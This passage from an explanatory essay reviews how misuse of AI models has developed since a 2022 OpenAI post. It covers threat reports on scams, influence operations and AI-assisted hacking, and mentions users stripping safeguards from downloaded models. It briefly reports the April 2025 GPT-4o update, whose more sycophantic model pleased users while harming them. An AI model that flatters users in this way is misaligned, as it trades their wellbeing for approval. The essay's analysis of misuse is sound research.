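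Narayanan and Kapoor wanted companies to settle such questions with data. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they called on AI companies to publish transparency reports like those of social media platforms. For each kind of harmful output, a company would explain:

- how it defines the harm and detects it
- how often it occurred during the period
- how the company enforces its rules, and how well that works
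- what safeguards it uses, such as filters, and how well they work

They wanted the reports to cover deliberate abuse, reliance on wrong medical or legal advice, and harmful output that nobody had requested. They argued that this was practical because a company can estimate how often each problem occurs from a small sample of conversations. Classifiers could pick out the relevant conversations for people to judge. OpenAI's moderation paper had already shown that a company could sample its traffic this way.

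Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to object that reports would require them to pay for experts and coverage of many languages, damage their reputations, and give competitors information about their customers. They answered that companies should bear the cost, that the reports were meant to expose poor safeguards, and that more competition would be good for consumers. Propaganda poses a harder problem because it is difficult to recognise from the text alone, so a report could estimate violent content well but influence operations poorly.

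In February 2024, almost two years after the post, OpenAI published its first threat report, which described malicious accounts it had found and banned. It has continued to publish these reports, and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) is built around case studies. A good argument for this format is that investigators at other companies can use a detailed case to recognise the same group, while a count of banned accounts may rise only because the provider has started looking harder. But case studies cannot show how common misuse is, which was the purpose of incident statistics.

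In October 2025 OpenAI released figures on the prevalence of distress among ChatGPT's users, rather than misuse. It estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In DT Next, Adler called the release a small step. He complained that OpenAI had left out earlier figures, so nobody could tell whether the problem was getting better or worse, and proposed regular reports, perhaps every quarter. He pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other kinds of safety data. The figures did show that OpenAI could estimate how often rare and sensitive conversations occur.

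### Safety and commercial value

Brundage and his colleagues based their third lesson, that safety research has commercial value, mainly on developers' preference for InstructGPT over the original GPT-3. They gave no figure for this, but Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had tested people's preferences directly in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their hired evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so training a model to do what people ask had made up for a hundredfold difference in size.

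Among the more mundane benefits, Brundage and his colleagues noted that customers no longer had to fill their prompts with examples of what they wanted, and that rate limits meant to stop spam also helped them control their spending. Brundage told SuperDataScience that safety could be "a win-win scenario" and that he hoped its usefulness would lead other companies to adopt it. He added that nobody should count on that happening, which was one reason governments needed to think ahead.

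InstructGPT also shows why the two goals can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model that follows its user's intentions better is also easier to misuse. A spammer benefits as much as an honest copywriter from a model that writes clearly and follows instructions. The research made GPT-3 more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text by accident, but protecting against malicious users required other measures, such as monitoring and bans.

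The April 2025 GPT-4o update revealed another weakness in the argument. If customers prefer the safer model, a company can improve safety by giving people what they like. But users in OpenAI's tests seemed to like the more sycophantic model. The post had allowed for conflicts between a user and society but had not discussed a model that pleases its users while harming them.

Brundage and his colleagues had also written that OpenAI was committed to safety research even when it conflicted with commercial value. Jan Leike, who had worked on both InstructGPT and the post, resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than all of humanity. In his public explanation, which Nolan quotes, he said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team after he and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever,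 left. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% of computing power.

Leike was not responding to the post, and his complaint does not contradict the InstructGPT result. That research improved a product OpenAI was already selling, whereas the Superalignment team was preparing for systems that did not yet exist and had much less to offer current customers. His complaint is evidence about what OpenAI did when safety had no quick commercial return, though it comes from someone who had lost an internal argument.

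Adler made a related complaint about competition. The post had quoted OpenAI's 2018 charter, which warned of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". In DT Next, Adler recalled that the charter included this warning when he interviewed at OpenAI in 2020. He contrasted it with OpenAI's response to the Chinese competitor DeepSeek in early 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new rival "invigorating" and said the company would bring some releases forward.

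## Whether misuse developed as the post expected

The best records of misuse since the post are the threat reports that OpenAI began publishing in February 2024 and similar reports from Anthropic. The companies choose which cases to publish, so the reports show that a kind of misuse occurs but not its share of all misuse. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic warned that its cases were the most notable and novel it had found, not typical ones. Four of the seven case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report concern influence operations, but propaganda may be a much smaller part of what the company bans.

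### Fraud and harassment

The post implied that misuse would range well beyond political disinformation, and it has. In February 2026 OpenAI described a romance scam that very likely originated in Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. Paid advertisements for a fake dating and escort service led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot directed victims to Telegram, where scammers pressed them to pay for increasingly expensive "missions", using ChatGPT to write and translate the messages. Judging by what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

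Another group, also very likely in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six law firms that promised to recover the money, then demanded fees in advance. The group had ChatGPT make a fake New York bar association card, but mostly used it to translate messages to and from victims. OpenAI had also taken down investment scams earlier. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. They wrote scripts that produced résumés in bulk, each with a consistent work history and references to suit the job.

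Some of the harassment came from a government. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese state. The reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its methods included abusing social media complaint systems to target dissidents' accounts, forging documents, and impersonating American officials to intimidate people.

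One person may combine several kinds of misuse. The security company Trend Micro traced a man who used Google's Gemini to write posts in the voice of a patriotic American veteran. He also promoted a cryptocurrency token and used Gemini to help him hack and steal credentials.

The post was right about the breadth of misuse, but these cases are weaker support for its claim that developers learn things from deployment that they cannot learn from research. GPT-3's developers had listed phishing, fraud and pretexting in 2020, and the Indonesian romance scam is pretexting with a chatbot. Researchers had foreseen the general type of misuse, though probably not details such as scammers posing as lawyers to target people who had already been robbed.

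OpenAI's early lists of possible misuse did not include office work, which has turned out to be common. The romance scammers had ChatGPT draft daily reports estimating how much more money they could extract from each victim. The people behind a Chinese influence operation used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing step by step how they set it up, according to WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Such documents help investigators a great deal because the operators explain their own work in them.

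### Influence operations

The workshop mentioned in the post led to a January 2023 report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, by Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry and colleagues at Georgetown's CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Goldstein and his colleagues expected cheap machine writing to attract more propagandists and to help firms that run campaigns for hire. Existing campaigns could grow and try new tactics, such as chatbots that talk to people individually. The text might also become more persuasive, and harder to detect because operators would no longer have to paste the same message repeatedly. They discussed countermeasures at every stage, from building a model to teaching readers to judge what they see, and thought that none would be enough alone.

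Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were less worried. In their March 2023 article on Meta's LLaMA model, they argued that propagandists could already produce false stories cheaply, and that the harder part was getting them in front of people who might believe them. If they were right, a model that writes almost for free would save propagandists very little.

The first evidence from OpenAI supported them. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), the company reported that its services had not significantly increased the audiences of the five operations it had found. None scored above 2 on the six-category Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, devised the scale for Brookings in 2020 to compare how far operations spread beyond their own accounts and what effect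 they have.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", false claims from China about ChatGPT's security |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | "Nine-emdash Line", a Chinese comment campaign |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences | The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank promoted from Russia |
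| 4 | Into mainstream media | "Bogus Bylines", articles from Iran under false names |
| 5 | Amplification by well-known people, such as politicians | "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | None |

OpenAI has placed most of the operations it has rated in the lowest two categories. It reported that most posts from "Tech and Tariffs" drew little or no visible engagement, and that the only replies to a "Nine-emdash Line" post often came from the network's own accounts. In *Cheap Tricks*, Graphika, a company that studies online networks, also found that some AI-enabled operations relied on mass-produced, low-quality material that got minimal engagement.

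The ratings are judgements, and OpenAI has had to revisit at least one. In 2024 it placed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI later acknowledged that researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, had shown that the partnerships were probably fictional.

"Dark Clark" went much further. OpenAI described it on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and rated it Category 5. It was the first operation OpenAI had reported disrupting at that level, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026). The operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader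 whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The same group spread a fake recording in Bolivia during anti-government protests. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim, as Johnson reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

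ChatGPT wrote little of the campaign's content. NPR reported that the operatives used it mainly for reports to their superiors and that AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. The operatives also ran a research organisation whose staff in Latin America wrote most of its material and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. ChatGPT's contributions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

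A Category 5 rating describes the whole campaign, so it doesn't show how much the model contributed. "Dark Clark" confirms that influence operations remain a risk, but not that AI made this one more effective. The operatives reached a wide audience by deceiving schools and journalists, as propagandists did long before language models. They also took credit for events they had not caused. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that their reliance on ChatGPT had helped get them caught.

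Distribution also explains much of the difference between successful and unsuccessful posts. In February 2026, OpenAI described a content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar. Of the posts the operators generated in a single batch, some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably made the difference. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the same model wrote all the posts.

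### Comments and articles

In 2022, OpenAI suggested that short-form content could be a greater risk than long-form content, and propagandists have used its models to write many comments. In June 2026, *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* described a group, probably at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, that posed as ordinary Americans on X. The group complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills and linked to genuine news stories. It also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. The case fits the expectation about propaganda for hire in the 2023 report. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity or shifted public opinion.

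Long articles have spread more widely. In *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025), OpenAI described accounts probably based in China that generated short comments in English and long news articles in Spanish. News sites in Latin America published the articles. OpenAI said this was the first time it had seen a Chinese actor plant long anti-American articles in the region's mainstream media.

The Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" allows the closest comparison, because the same people tried both articles and social media comments. They invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026 and became more frequent after the war between the United States and Iran began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*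 (2026). Antoniuk reported that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that the operation's comments got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

That gap exaggerates the difference in influence. An article in an established outlet can reach Category 4 because of where it appears, even if hardly anyone reads it, and Johnson noted that the Iranian stories often drew few comments or reactions. But a large number of comments might mislead people about what their neighbours think without ever making the news, and the Breakout Scale is poor at detecting that kind of harm.

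The Iranian case also complicates the argument about distribution. Linvill told NPR that AI had helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar Iranian operation a few years earlier. When an editor decides what gets published, better writing can improve distribution. The old cap on output length would have inconvenienced these operators, but they could have polished their articles a few paragraphs at a time.

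*Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study in the journal PNAS Nexus by Morgan Wack, Darren Linvill and colleagues, examined DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles in 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. But the study compared one site with its own past, so something else may have changed at the same time, and the survey did not measure how many people DCWeekly reached or influenced.

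The record supports OpenAI's concern about the volume of short-form content, because operators can produce comments in bulk and have often done so. In the published cases, however, articles tended to reach more people, especially in outlets that already had an audience. Operators can also use comments to support a later article. WGBH reported that the operators in the Chinese operation with the performance review generated critical comments about a Taiwanese video game, then a long article claiming that the game had provoked a widespread backlash.

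### Hacking

OpenAI had prepared for people to use its coding model Codex to make malware, but the 2022 post gave no example of anyone doing so. Evidence supporting this concern came later. In its first threat report, in February 2024, OpenAI described how hackers working for states had used its models for tasks such as research, debugging code and drafting phishing messages. OpenAI thought the models gave them only limited help beyond what other tools already offered.

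Over the next two years, the models took on more of the work. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI described Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and asked how to automate more of this with the Chinese model DeepSeek. A month later, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in only for key decisions.

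In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking more effective and efficient over the next two years, and make attacks more frequent and intense.

In September 2026, Anthropic again reported cyber operations among other kinds of misuse. None of the hackers in that report had used Anthropic's most powerful classes of model, Fable and Mythos, so they did not need the strongest systems available. In December 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described an experienced hacker who used open-source AI tools to break into three organisations in five days (Johnson, *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go*, 2026). The hacker's feedback improved the attack each time.

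Published cases of misuse might have risen only because companies are looking harder. The change in what the models did is better evidence of growing misuse, because they helped with parts of an attack in 2024 and could carry out most of one by late 2025. This limits what OpenAI could have learned about malware from its first two years of deployment, which could show how people would use GPT-3 and Codex but not how they would use much more capable models.

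### Emotional dependence and downloadable models

The post's account of misuse left out emotional dependence on chatbots. This dependence is not misuse, because someone who comes to rely on a chatbot for love or reassurance usually breaks no rule and intends no harm. A provider that looks only for malicious users will therefore miss it. The Cambodian scammers tried to create attachment, but it can also form without a scammer. OpenAI had an early sign of this in the AI Dungeon crisis, according to Steven Adler, but did not publish its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users until October 2025.

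OpenAI's approach also depended on seeing what users did, which no provider can do with a downloaded model. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre on strategic communications, tested how easily people could use eight leading language models for influence operations. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, it reported vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80% and warned of acute risks from open-source models whose safety controls users had removed. The tests measured what the models could do and did not count real operations.

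In one real case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help and that the wider effort ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. OpenAI learned about those models only because the user shared the reports.
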